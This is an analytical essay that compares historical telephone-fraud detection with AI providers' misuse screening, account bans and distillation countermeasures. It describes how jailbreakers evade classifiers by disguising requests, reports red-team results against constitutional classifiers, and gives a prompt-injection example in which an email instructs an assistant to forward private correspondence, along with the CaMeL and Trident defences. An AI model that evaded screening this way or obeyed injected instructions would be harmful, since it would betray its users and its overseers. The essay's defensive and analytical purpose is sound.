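An AI provider can examine every conversation for any kind of misuse it chooses. A full screening system usually has several stages. A classifier checks the prompt, and if it finds a forbidden request, the model never answers. Another check runs as the model writes its answer and can stop the answer partway through. The provider may later search stored conversations with slower, more thorough software, which can also connect messages that looked harmless separately. Staff then read some of the flagged conversations. They may decide that nothing is wrong, warn the user, close the account or, in rare cases, tell the police.

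Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for the first two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, describes a system that screens prompts with one classifier and answers with another. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, and used it to generate artificial training examples for the classifiers. When a new danger appears, the company can change the list and generate more examples.

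*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's later versions, reports that this first system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real requests. The first system also judged an answer without seeing the request. People get past such screens mainly by disguising a request or its answer so that neither looks harmful by itself. Anthropic therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and answer together.

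That was more robust but took 50% more computation, so the next step was to screen in two stages. A simple check screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The simple check in the final version is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the model already computes while it writes. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier. The final system sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier.

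Anthropic tested each version by inviting people to attack it. They had to find one method that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Software graded each answer against what an unprotected model would give, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

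| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, prompt and answer separately | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first row is a newer implementation of the 2025 design, so it refused fewer requests than the original. Cost fell sharply. The differences in robustness between the last three versions are less certain, because they rest on eight successful attacks in total. In about 1,700 hours of work, testers found no method that made the final version answer all eight questions in the required detail. Experts outside the main test had found one for the previous version, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

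In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe alone let only about 1.4% of attacks succeed. Disguising a request also left the attacker with less accurate answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with another.

These are good results for a narrow category of content. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can flag the text without much information about the user. Fraud is harder to screen for because a polite email asking a customer to update their payment details may be a company's real notice or a thief's imitation, and the words can be identical. A wiretap on two swindlers would probably have revealed what they intended, but a swindler can ask a model for the email without telling it what the email is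 for.

### Does wiretap law apply to a party to the conversation?

Section 2511(2)(d) allows a private person to intercept a communication if they are a party to it or if one of the parties has consented, unless they intend to commit a crime or a civil wrong. A provider that runs its own chatbot has a strong argument that it is a party, since the user is talking to its system, and it can also point to terms of use in which the user agreed to screening. The section also forbids providers to divulge messages in transit, except those sent to the provider itself.

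The ban on random monitoring is unlikely to help the user either. It applies to wire communication services, which under the present statute are essentially services that carry voices, and most chatbot messages are typed. Even when people speak to a model aloud, the provider can argue that it is a party to the conversation.

The answer is less clear when another company stands between the AI company and the user. If a bank builds its customer-service assistant on an AI company's model, the customer is talking to the bank, and a court might regard the AI company either as the bank's tool or as an outsider listening in. The bank's consent would probably be enough under federal law, but some states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent. The same problem arises when an AI assistant joins a call between two people to take notes.

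*Clegg* suggests a different limit, which depends on the government's role in the search. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, did not apply to Hubbard's recordings, because he was working for the telephone company and the FBI did not know that he would record any voices. Gee wrote that if the government knows of a private search in advance and acquiesces in it, it becomes a government search. A provider that screens for its own reasons is in much the same position as Hubbard. If officials told it what to look for, a defendant could argue that it was searching on their behalf.

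So federal wiretap law probably leaves most providers free to screen their own chatbots. Privacy statutes and providers' promises to customers may restrict them more than wiretap law does. Some business customers' contracts, for example, bar the provider from storing conversations. The provider can still screen those conversations as they happen but cannot review them afterwards.

### How many innocent people does a classifier flag?

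Even a very accurate classifier will flag mostly innocent people if misuse is rare enough. Suppose a provider receives one billion messages a day, and one in a million seeks help with a serious crime. Suppose its classifier flags 95% of the criminal messages and wrongly flags 0.05% of the innocent ones. The first three figures are illustrative round numbers. The last is the share of all requests that Anthropic's final system refused, rightly or wrongly, so it is a cautious stand-in for that system's false alarm rate.

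There would then be 1,000 criminal messages a day, of which the classifier would catch 950. It would also flag about 500,000 innocent ones. If each came from a different user, that would be about 526 innocent users for every real case. In general, the number of innocent messages flagged for each real one is

f × (1 − p) ÷ (s × p)

where p is the share of messages that are criminal, s is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of innocent messages that it flags by mistake. The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows precisely. If one message in 10,000 were criminal, the provider would flag about five innocent messages for each real one. If it were one in 100 million, the number would be more than 50,000.

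At these rates, someone who sends ten messages a day would set off a false alarm about twice a year on average. A chemistry teacher or a virologist would set off many more than someone who uses the model to plan holidays.

How much this matters depends on the consequence. If the model only declines one answer, 526 mistakes for each dangerous answer prevented may be acceptable when the danger is a biological weapon. The same ratio would be terrible if the provider closed accounts, and worse if it sent names to the police.

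Human review can reduce the errors, but if a reviewer took two minutes over each flagged message, the provider in this example would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight hours a day. A second automatic check on the flagged messages that cleared 99% of the innocent ones and kept 90% of the criminal ones would leave about 5,000 innocent messages and 855 criminal ones, which 25 people could read. The second check would have to make different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did, which is one reason combining them worked well.

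The rule in *Clegg* also reduces false alarms, because it requires a reason to suspect someone before monitoring starts. If a tip or an odd pattern of use narrowed the search to messages of which one in ten was criminal, the same classifier would flag only one innocent message for every 211 criminal ones. A provider that wants to take serious action against users would do better to look for such grounds before reading conversations.

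### Privacy, and the tool telephone companies lacked

Kertz told the senators that people should be able to use the telephone as confidently as they talk face to face, and that it would be much less useful without that confidence. The same is true of chatbots, perhaps more so, because people ask them about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and some will stop if they think a stranger may read the question. Screening every conversation for crime is also very close to what Congress prohibited for telephone calls in 1968. A person asking a chatbot about a medical problem should arguably have as much privacy as one telephoning a friend about it.

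Defenders of screening can reply that an AI provider, unlike a telephone company, has to process its customers' words anyway. If a classifier finds nothing and keeps no record of its own, no person learns anything about the user. Screening can also prevent harm, whereas a telephone company that overheard a crime could usually only report it. Because telephone companies had no comparable tool, their poor record against crimes that did not cost them money is weak evidence about what AI providers could do with screening.

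The reply is most convincing for automatic refusals in a few very dangerous categories, and much weaker when staff read conversations or the provider looks for every kind of wrongdoing. A company can extend a classifier from nerve agents to tax evasion or political protest by changing a list, and users might never find out. Long had a similar worry about AT&T's observing rooms, which existed to check service quality but could have served other purposes.

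The law could allow the first kind of screening and restrict the rest. It could require providers to publish the categories they screen for and their error rates, and to have specific grounds before a person reads a conversation. That would resemble the 1968 compromise, which let machines and employees check the service at random but required a reason before a company investigated a particular customer. This approach would work only for hosted models, because someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the classifier out.

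## Finding fraud in call records, and abusive accounts in AI usage data

Telephone companies caught many fraudsters without hearing what they said. They looked at how long a call lasted, which number it went to and what signals crossed the line. AI providers hold similar data about every account, as well as the conversations, and use it to find groups of abusive accounts.

### How the blue box worked

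The Bell Laboratories patent *Method and apparatus for detecting irregular telephone calls* (Keys and Ratti, 1980) describes step by step how a caller used the blue box's imitation tones to get a free call.

1. The caller dialled a toll-free number, or a cheap one nearby. The billing equipment recorded that number and waited for someone to answer.
2. While the telephone was ringing, the caller played the 2,600-cycle tone. The distant exchange treated this as the end of the call and dropped it. The caller's own exchange kept the line open, because the caller had not hung up.
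3. The caller stopped the tone. The distant exchange treated the silence as a new call and signalled that it was ready for a number.
4. The caller entered another number with the box's other tones, and the exchange connected it.
5. When somebody answered, the billing equipment charged for the first number.

The tones were not secret. A maker of blue boxes told Ron Rosenbaum for a 1971 Esquire article (republished with notes by Nieman Storyboard) that he had found the frequencies in a journal at an engineering library and built a working box in about 12 hours. He said Bell later had the journal withdrawn from libraries, but by then the frequencies were circulating among hobbyists.

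Kleinfield reported in *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system* (New York Times, 1978) that AT&T had questioned 653 blue-box users in the previous few years, and that nearly half were businessmen. The next largest group was criminals, who used the box because it left no record of the real call.

The third step made the caller detectable because, when the distant exchange signalled that it was ready, the caller's exchange briefly registered what looked like an answer. This signal was shorter than a real answer but longer than those caused by electrical noise. Keys and Ratti's system looked for signals of that length and then timed the rest of the call. An honest caller who got no answer would soon hang up, so if the connection stayed open past a set time, the computer recorded the line. It also compared the dialled number with a list of numbers that blue-box users favoured and,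 if a tone receiver was free, recorded the second number.

### The Las Vegas investigations

Between April and October 1973, the Central Telephone Company of Nevada gave the FBI about 32 telephone numbers whose users it suspected of having blue boxes. Neil Beller, a lawyer for the company, and the FBI agent Michael Simon later explained the procedure to the National Wiretap Commission, in testimony that Full Disclosure reprints.

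The company started with a computer printout of calls to toll-free numbers. Some customers appeared to have spent 20 or 30 minutes talking to New York directory information or to the airline TWA's information office, which Beller thought implausible. The company then attached a recorder to a suspected customer's line. The recorder printed a paper tape showing whether the customer was using a device.

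Simon brought a grand jury subpoena for the tape and the subscriber's name and address. Agents watched the house to check that the subscriber existed, since some subscribers had given false names. Simon called the toll-free number to confirm where it led, wrote an affidavit and obtained a search warrant from a magistrate. Agents waited near the house until the company's technician reported that someone was using a blue box on the line, and Simon then radioed them to go in. One suspect, Frank Scaramuzzo, had put his box down to answer the door and left the telephone off the hook. He called his lawyer in front of an agent and, by Simon's account, admitted using the box.

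The investigations led to five prosecutions. Federal prosecutors declined seven other cases, including one against a man who had built a box two and a half feet long that his wife used to call her mother in Miami once a week. In some searches, agents found no device. The call records were only partly responsible for the five prosecutions. Informants supplied the first leads in two of them, and in a third the FBI was already wiretapping the suspect's home for another reason when it heard a visitor struggling with a blue box.

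One of the men the informants named was Frank Masterana, a gambler who used public telephones and watched the doors for agents. The FBI had to follow him for days to learn which exchanges he used. The company could then tell within ten minutes whether he was using a box, and agents arrested him in a telephone booth with two boxes.

The witnesses doubted that the method would work in a large city. Karl Berolzheimer, a lawyer for the parent company, said that Las Vegas was flat and compact, with low buildings and wide streets, and that the FBI and the prosecutors were unusually interested because of illegal gambling. Simon had spent ten years in Chicago and could not imagine agents reaching a high-rise apartment within the few minutes a call might last. If they came too late, they might find the box but not know who had used it. William Caming, the AT&T lawyer, agreed and said that most of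 the Bell companies' cases lacked such favourable circumstances.

AT&T did not know what share of blue-box users it caught, even though it ran the network and was losing its own money. In *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article in the Bell System's own magazine, Gum and Oxford report that in 1976 police nationwide arrested 160 users of blue boxes and similar devices, and courts convicted 144 of them. That 90% conviction rate covers only people who had been caught. Gum and Oxford put provable losses from electronic devices at about $1 million a year and say the true total may be many times greater. Rosenbaum later learned of an internal company memo that put the total at $50 million.

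The losses were nonetheless small for a company of AT&T's size. The company estimated all toll fraud in 1977 at $27 million, about 0.15% of its $18 billion in toll revenue. AT&T told Kleinfield that the losses would grow to hundreds of millions if it didn't work hard to fight fraud, which is plausible but couldn't be tested. The company eventually made blue boxes useless by moving the control signals off the voice path.

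### Looking for unusual customers

By the 1990s thieves had a new method, called cloning. Mobile phones broadcast their identification numbers without encryption, and a thief with cheap radio equipment could copy the numbers into another phone. The owner got the bill for the thief's calls. The calls contained no odd signal that would expose the thief, because they were ordinary calls that appeared to come from a valid phone.

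Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, looked for changes in each customer's habits instead. Their system first learned patterns that often appeared when someone cloned a phone, such as night calls from the Bronx. It then measured how much each customer normally did the same thing, over 30 days without fraud. After that, it gave each new day a score:

score = (today's minutes − average minutes) ÷ standard deviation

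The standard deviation measures how much the customer's use normally varies from day to day. In Fawcett and Provost's example, a customer calls from the Bronx for an average of five minutes a night, with a standard deviation of two minutes. A night with 15 minutes of calls scores (15 − 5) ÷ 2 = 5, which is very unusual. A night with three minutes scores zero because the system ignores nights below the average. If the standard deviation were ten minutes, the same 15 minutes would score only 1.

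The finished detector combined 11 such measures and raised an alarm when their weighted total was high enough. Fawcett and Provost estimated that a false alarm cost the company $5 of an analyst's time, and that missed fraud cost 40 cents a minute. They tested several methods on sets of 5,000 customer-days, a fifth of them fraudulent.

| Method | Average cost of errors |
|---|---|
| Raise an alarm every day for everyone | $20,000 |
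| Never raise an alarm | $18,111 |
| Look for overlapping calls and impossible journeys | $17,578 |
| Look for high usage | $6,938 |
| Combine 13 hand-designed profiles | $6,557 |
| Fawcett and Provost's system | $5,403 |

An impossible journey might be a call from Los Angeles 20 minutes after one from New York on the same account. Alarms for such journeys were nearly always right, but most fraud never triggered one, and profiles found far more of it. The savings would be smaller on a network with much less fraud, because a larger share of the alarms would be false.

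The company could also use these costs to work out how sure it should be before acting. A day of missed fraud cost about $18 on average, so an alarm was worth raising whenever the probability of fraud exceeded 5 ÷ (5 + 18), or about 22%.

Fawcett and Provost could not reliably classify single calls, because honest customers sometimes make strange ones, so they had to look at a whole day's calls at a time. Much AI misuse is probably also hard to identify from a single request. One request to translate a flirtatious message is weak evidence of a scam, but an account that translates hundreds of them a day, sent to different people and all leading to a request for money, is much easier to recognise as one.

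### The caller who comes back

A phone company that disconnects a fraudster may soon be serving the same person under a stolen name. In *Communities of Interest*, Cortes, Pregibon and Volinsky (2001) found a way for AT&T to recognise such people by whom they called. A fraudster can easily take a new name and address, but most people still want to talk to the same friends and associates.

For each telephone number, the AT&T system kept a short list of the numbers it exchanged the most calls with, usually nine in each direction. It updated the list daily, so that old contacts faded over about a month. It then compared the lists of new accounts with those of accounts the company had recently closed for fraud. A simple measure of similarity is twice the number of shared entries divided by the total length of the two lists. If a closed account and a new one each have nine entries and share six,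 they score 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67. Two strangers who share only an airline's number would score 2 ÷ 18, or 0.11. The AT&T researchers also gave more weight to numbers that few other people called, since a shared airline number is weak evidence that two accounts belong to the same person.

They used the same lists to judge new customers by their contacts. One week after an account opened, the system counted how many of the numbers around it belonged to known fraudsters. In 105 cases that the researchers gave to AT&T's security staff, the likelihood of fraud rose with that count. *Fraud Detection in Telecommunications* (Becker, Volinsky and Wilks, 2009), a history by AT&T statisticians, describes owners of adult chat lines who obtained toll-free numbers by posing as flower shops or candy stores, left the bill unpaid and started again under another name. AT&T found the next number through their regular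 callers. Those callers had not necessarily done anything wrong, so the company needed people to investigate before it acted. Becker and colleagues say that matching closed accounts to new ones "drastically improved" the amount of fraud AT&T found, but give no figures.

### Linking and banning AI accounts

AI providers also try to find the person or organisation behind a group of accounts. Clues can include a shared payment card, network address or supplier of disposable email addresses, as well as similar requests or activity at the same hours. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a group of accounts whose users claimed to represent a Hong Kong firm. Investigators concluded that the accounts probably came from mainland China, partly because the users worked mainland business hours and wrote in simplified characters.

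AI usage data, however, has no close equivalent of AT&T's calling lists. A swindler who opens a new telephone account still has to call the same associates, but one who opens a new AI account talks only to the model. To recognize a returning user, the provider has to rely on other signs, such as reused instructions, the same unfinished computer code or a link to the same fake dating site. It can see these because it has the text of conversations, whereas AT&T did not have the content of calls. A careful user can change all of these signs, for example by asking another model to reword the instructions. Matching new accounts to old ones also requires the provider to keep data from closed accounts, which privacy rules and customer contracts may limit.

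AI providers ban large numbers of accounts. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 in the first half of 2025. The campaign group No AI Lockout quotes the company's figure for the second half of 2025 as 1.45 million. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

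Those 11.4 million bans involved fewer than 11.4 million people, because one organisation can open thousands of accounts. Not all the bans were for crimes, since the grounds include breaking the terms of service and using Claude from a country that Anthropic does not serve. The increase may reflect more abuse, better detection, more users or automatically created accounts that the company closes at once.

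The appeal figures are also hard to interpret. In the second half of 2025, users appealed 52,000 bans and Anthropic reversed 1,700, about 3% of the appeals and 0.1% of all bans. If most banned accounts were disposable, few of their owners would bother to appeal. Some wrongly banned users probably don't appeal either, and Anthropic decides the appeals itself, so 0.1% is not a reliable error rate.

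### What the threat reports can show

Providers also publish accounts of particular cases. OpenAI's February report describes a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men with a fake dating service. The scam's workers used ChatGPT to write romantic messages, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and estimate how much money to take from each victim in a final payment they called the "kill". Some told the model that they were scammers, in one case while asking for tax advice. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one business customer whose software used its models automatically.

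The workers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of victims at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this because it could see what the scammers typed but not the bank transfers.

The same report shows that a ban or a refusal may achieve little by itself. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister from ChatGPT, which refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation in Latin America in which much of the published material was original research by local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for. Closing the operation's ChatGPT accounts would not have stopped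 those employees.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including Russian espionage, extortion by criminal hackers and a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic says it stopped the activity in every case, but it chose the cases and says they are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse.

These reports are good evidence that providers can find some serious operations, including ones that use many accounts. They cannot show what share of misuse providers miss, because they cover only cases that were found. They also don't show how often banned groups returned unnoticed. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had banned another Cambodian scam operation and blocked it from registering new accounts. An outsider would want to know whether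 those blocks held.

Customer complaints gave telephone companies a partial check on how much fraud they missed. Becker and colleagues explain that millions of customers read their bills every month, and AT&T used their complaints about calls they had not made to estimate how much fraud its system had overlooked. AI providers lack this check because the victim of a romance scam, for example, never sees the scammer's ChatGPT account. When police seize a scammer's computer, they could identify the AI accounts on it, and the provider could report how many it had already flagged. Independent testers could also open accounts, imitate known scams and measure how long the provider took to notice.

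### Stolen keys and copied models

Software that uses a hosted model sends an access key, a long password the provider uses to identify which account to charge. Anthropic's September report describes hackers who broke into companies, found such keys and used them to run further attacks. They used one key for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed another company. A French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

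Using a stolen API key is very similar to cloning a phone. The thief's use is added to an honest customer's, the customer may get the bill, and the records point to the wrong person. Fawcett and Provost expected their method to work for any fraud of this kind, including some computer break-ins. If a key normally used to answer shoppers' questions is suddenly used to scan other companies' networks, the change should be easy to spot.

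A thief can make detection harder by using busy accounts. Suppose one key's owner sends an average of 100 requests a day with a standard deviation of 20, and another's sends 10,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000. If a thief adds 1,000 requests to an average day, the first key's traffic is 50 standard deviations above its average and the second's only 0.5. The political hacker did something like this, switching among several stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. A provider would then have to look at the kind of request as well as the number. Telephone fraud could also run for about three weeks, according to Becker and colleagues, if the company waited for the monthly bill. That delay was expensive for telephone calls, and it is far worse for AI-run intrusions, some of which take only hours.

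A different problem is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This is an ordinary technique when the stronger model's owner allows it, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing it secretly and on a huge scale. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 a day per account, which would be extraordinary for a person chatting but perhaps not for a programmer running several automated agents. The pattern is much clearer when the provider looks at the accounts together.

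Alibaba sent requests through a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through people's homes to hide where the requests came from. When Anthropic banned the pool, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second one. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind such accounts before acting, instead of banning them one by one. OpenAI has found similar networks. It linked more than 15,000 accounts to one attempt to copy the model behind ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

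These cases show that providers can recognise coordinated networks, but also that well-funded users can keep replacing their accounts. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges that took place before or while it was stopping the campaign, so a lot of copying had probably succeeded.

### Who loses money when misuse goes unnoticed

AT&T looked for toll fraud because it lost money on unpaid calls. Phone cloning hurt mobile companies even more directly, because they had to pay other companies for the thief's calls, refund the customer and deal with congested networks. Fawcett and Provost note that annoyed customers might also leave. A swindler who paid the telephone bill caused none of these losses, and the systems that found blue boxes did not look for swindlers.

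Most AI misuse resembles the paying swindler. The victims of the Indonesian dating scam lost money, but OpenAI did not, and the business customer's automated requests may have brought in revenue. This could greatly affect when a company raises an alarm. Suppose a wrongful investigation costs an AI company $5, as in Fawcett and Provost's estimate, and a missed scammer costs it $1. If the company considers only its own costs, it should act when it is more than 83% sure that an account belongs to a scammer. If it also counted a $1,000 loss to the victim, it should act at about 0.5%. Nearly everyone investigated at that level of suspicion would be innocent, so the company should look more closely at the account rather than ban it.

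Providers have other reasons to look for misuse. A scandal could drive away customers or bring new regulation, lawsuits over users' crimes are multiplying, and many employees care about preventing harm. Anthropic, for example, runs weapons classifiers that use computing power and block some legitimate requests, which a company interested only in short-term revenue would avoid. But these reasons are strongest for spectacular harms, because even a thousand small frauds won't cause a scandal if nobody traces them to a chatbot.

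Stolen keys and distillation are the main exceptions. A customer whose key has been stolen will dispute the bill, and distillation helps a competitor. Providers probably work especially hard to catch both, so success there would not show that they are equally good at finding romance scams. Regulators who want the same effort against other kinds of misuse may have to give providers a stronger incentive, through fines or liability for missed cases, or independent tests with published results.

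### Sharing what one company knows

Telephone companies could combine their evidence when they had to. In what Caming called the Bremson case, 14 Bell companies and two General Telephone companies jointly investigated a national network that made, sold and used blue boxes. The investigation ran from December 1971 to September 1972 and led to 20 arrests and at least 14 convictions. Cooperation was easier because most of the companies belonged to AT&T.

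Stopping telephone fraud became harder after customers could choose among competing long-distance companies. Becker and colleagues observed that when one company got better at stopping fraud, the fraudsters tended to move to its competitors. Engineers designed ways for competing companies to share data. The patent *Self-learning real-time prioritization of telecommunication fraud control actions*, for example, describes a central service that would examine call records from several companies, each with its own rules, though the patent does not prove that anyone used such a service.

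AI companies face the same problem. Anthropic says that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because their safeguards seemed weaker. Other abusers combine services. The user behind one Russian propaganda operation in OpenAI's February report used both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and the operators of the fake dating apps used other companies' models alongside Claude.

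Providers share information about some of these cases. OpenAI began investigating the Russian operation after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic passed its findings on the dating apps to the other AI companies involved. This resembles the cooperation in the Bremson case more than a shared system that checks every new account. Companies could run such a system without sharing anyone's conversations, by comparing coded versions of the payment cards, email addresses and network addresses of banned accounts and investigating when one reappeared. They would need a common way to correct mistakes, or one company's wrongful ban could shut an innocent person out of all of them.

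## Removing the opportunity by redesign

Arrests did not get rid of the blue box. As far as FBI agent Michael Simon knew, federal fraud law covered using one but not making or owning one, so agents had to prove that someone had used the device. In the mid-1970s, witnesses before the National Wiretap Commission proposed a statute that would punish making, selling, advertising or possessing such a device, or even the plans for it, with up to five years in prison. According to the newspaper Full Disclosure, the question of a new law became moot when the industry "plugged the technological holes". It argued that even a tougher statute would have required a permanent campaign against many thousands of users, far more than the police were arresting.

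### Moving the signals off the voice line

The blue box worked because exchanges treated tones on the voice line as commands. Engineers removed this weakness with common-channel signalling, in which exchanges send each other control messages over a separate data link that serves many trunks. AT&T put its first such link into service in 1976. A long-distance call then went roughly as follows.

1. The caller dialled, and the local exchange collected the number.
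2. The exchange handling the long-distance part of the call sent a data message to the next one, giving the number and the trunk it wanted to use.
3. The exchanges along the route passed the message on and connected the trunks, and the called telephone rang.
4. When somebody answered or hung up, another data message reported it, and the company charged for the call accordingly.

A caller could still play a 2,600-cycle tone, but the trunk carried it to the other end only as sound, because no equipment on that trunk responded to it. The caller had no access to the data link. The caller's digits still reached the local exchange along the voice line, but this did no harm because the exchange billed the caller for the number it received.

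The change took decades. A call might cross several trunks, and one old trunk on the route could be enough for a blue box to work. Bell Laboratories was still patenting its blue-box detector in 1980. A later version of the new system, Signalling System 7, became the standard during the 1980s, but an exchange in Wawina, Minnesota, kept trunks that responded to the old tone until 2006. The new system also connected calls faster and stopped signalling from tying up voice trunks, so AT&T had reasons other than fraud to pay for it.

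Separation stopped ordinary callers from controlling the trunks, but it did not stop misuse by people with access to the signalling network. Exchanges generally accepted messages from any connected company as genuine. Once hundreds of companies were connected, people with access could use false messages to track mobile phones or intercept texts.

### A phone that answers a new question each time

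Thieves could clone early American mobile phones because each phone identified itself with the same numbers on every call. With cryptographic authentication, the network instead sends the phone a challenge that requires a different response each time.

The phone and the phone company store the same secret number, which neither transmits during a call. When the phone requests service, the network sends it a random number. The phone combines that number with the secret, using a fixed formula, and sends back the result. The network does the same calculation and connects the call only if the results match. A thief who records the exchange gets a result that works only for that random number, which the network is very unlikely to send again. In GSM, the digital system that European companies launched in the early 1990s, the result is 32 binary digits long, so a random guess succeeds about once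 in 4.3 billion attempts.

American companies added a similar check during the 1990s, but phones built without it could not perform it. Until customers replaced those phones, companies had to rely on other defences, such as the usage profiles that Fawcett and Provost tested. Some analogue networks operated until 2008. Authentication therefore cannot explain all of the decline in cloning. Authentication also depends on a good formula. In 1998 researchers extracted the secrets from some GSM cards, although they needed the card itself. And the check proves only which phone is calling, so it did not stop people from opening accounts under false names.

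AI providers could fairly easily copy this redesign to protect access keys. Instead of using a fixed key, a provider could have the customer's computer sign each request with a secret it keeps, or issue keys that expire within an hour. A thief who found an old key in a file could not use it, though one who controlled the customer's computer could still send requests from there.

### The pay phones at the bus terminal

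Long-distance calling cards had the same weakness as early mobile phones, because anyone who learned the number could charge calls to it. By the late 1980s, "hustlers" at the Port Authority Bus Terminal in Manhattan were using stolen numbers to sell cheap international calls from the pay phones. In *Eliminating Pay Phone Toll Fraud at the Port Authority Bus Terminal*, the criminologists Bichler and Clarke describe a business worth millions of dollars a year, in which certain groups of phones were reportedly reserved for calls to China or India.

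The police had trouble gathering enough evidence for an arrest. When they did make an arrest, the hustler was often back the next day on bail. Officers eventually gave the problem low priority, and the trade sometimes went on in front of them.

In 1990 the terminal's managers hired consultants, who found 347 pay phones in the building, compared with 96 at Pennsylvania Station, which had considerably more commuters. The consultants surveyed more than 300 commuters and learned that most called home or the office for four or five minutes, paying with coins or reversing the charges. From the survey, the managers knew which functions they could remove without inconveniencing many lawful users.

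The terminal's first attempt, blocking direct international dialling at the end of 1990, failed. The hustlers left but soon found another route through the long-distance companies' access codes, which federal fair-competition rules prevented the terminal from blocking. Closing off 110 of the phones with gates outside rush hour worked much better, and revenue fell sharply, but staff had to put the gates up and take them down every day.

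The lasting solution was to reprogram the phones. The new software blocked international calls and disabled the keypad after a caller reached certain business numbers, because hustlers were using those companies' telephone systems to dial abroad. In a trial on 24 phones, calls longer than ten minutes fell from 713 to 388 over comparable 12-day periods, and calls longer than 100 minutes fell from 92 to 48. By June 1992 all the phones had the software. Bichler and Clarke report that the fraud then disappeared from the terminal, though some international calls still went through in tests that August. Between July 1994 and March 1995, nobody made an international call from the original 24 phones.

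The study had no comparison group, and the managers were making many other improvements at the time. But the hustlers came back after the first block and left after the later ones, which is good evidence that the changes to the phones drove them out. The telephone company had predicted that the fraud would simply move elsewhere. Revenue did not rise at the Port Authority's other buildings, and newspapers reported less fraud at the big railway stations, but hustlers who had scattered to pay phones on the street would not show up in either measure.

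The redesign was expensive for the people who had to approve it. The telephone company at first refused to change its phones, saying it would cost $350,000. The Port Authority's annual profit from the pay phones fell from about $2.6 million in 1990 to $750,000 in 1994, partly because there were fewer phones. Bichler and Clarke think the managers acted out of pride, because they were ashamed of running such a notorious building. Most of the telephone companies involved did not bear the cost of the fraud and gave little help.

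### Instructions and data in the same text

Language models have a weakness very similar to the one the blue box exploited, as Schneier (2024) points out in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*. The old telephone network carried commands and voices on the same line, and a model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. If someone asks an AI assistant to deal with their email, a stranger's message may contain an instruction to forward private correspondence, and the assistant may follow it. This attack, called prompt injection, doesn't require an account with the provider, so the provider may have no account to close.

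Schneier thought that AT&T's solution would not work for language models, because much of their usefulness comes from letting the data affect what they do. Labels in the text are not enough. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) points out that an attacker can forge them, but its theorem does not apply to systems built so that untrusted text cannot reach the parts that make decisions.

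In 2025 Google DeepMind published such a system, called CaMeL. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, wrote that it "seems like an important advance". CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL with an example in which a user asks for Bob's address to be found in their last email and a reminder sent to him.

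1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: get the last email, find Bob's address in it, send the reminder there.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. A separate model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no power to send messages or do anything else.
4. The software tags the address as having come from an untrusted email. Before sending the reminder, it checks whether its rules allow that address, and if not, it can ask the user.

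An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the program already exists. It could make the second model return the wrong address, so the software also tracks where each piece of data came from.

CaMeL's main drawback is that it has to plan before reading. If the user says "do what the caterer's email asks", the planning model has to plan without seeing the email's contents. *Trident* (2026) describes a successor whose planner can, as the task proceeds, send questions about the email to the model that reads it. The planner receives only answers from a fixed list, such as yes or no. The software counts how much information these answers could carry, up to a limit of β bits. It also counts other signals that an attacker might influence, such as a failed step, up to a limit of σ bits. With the trusted inputs and random choices held fixed, an attacker can choose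 among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action. If β is 3 and σ is 2, the maximum is 32.
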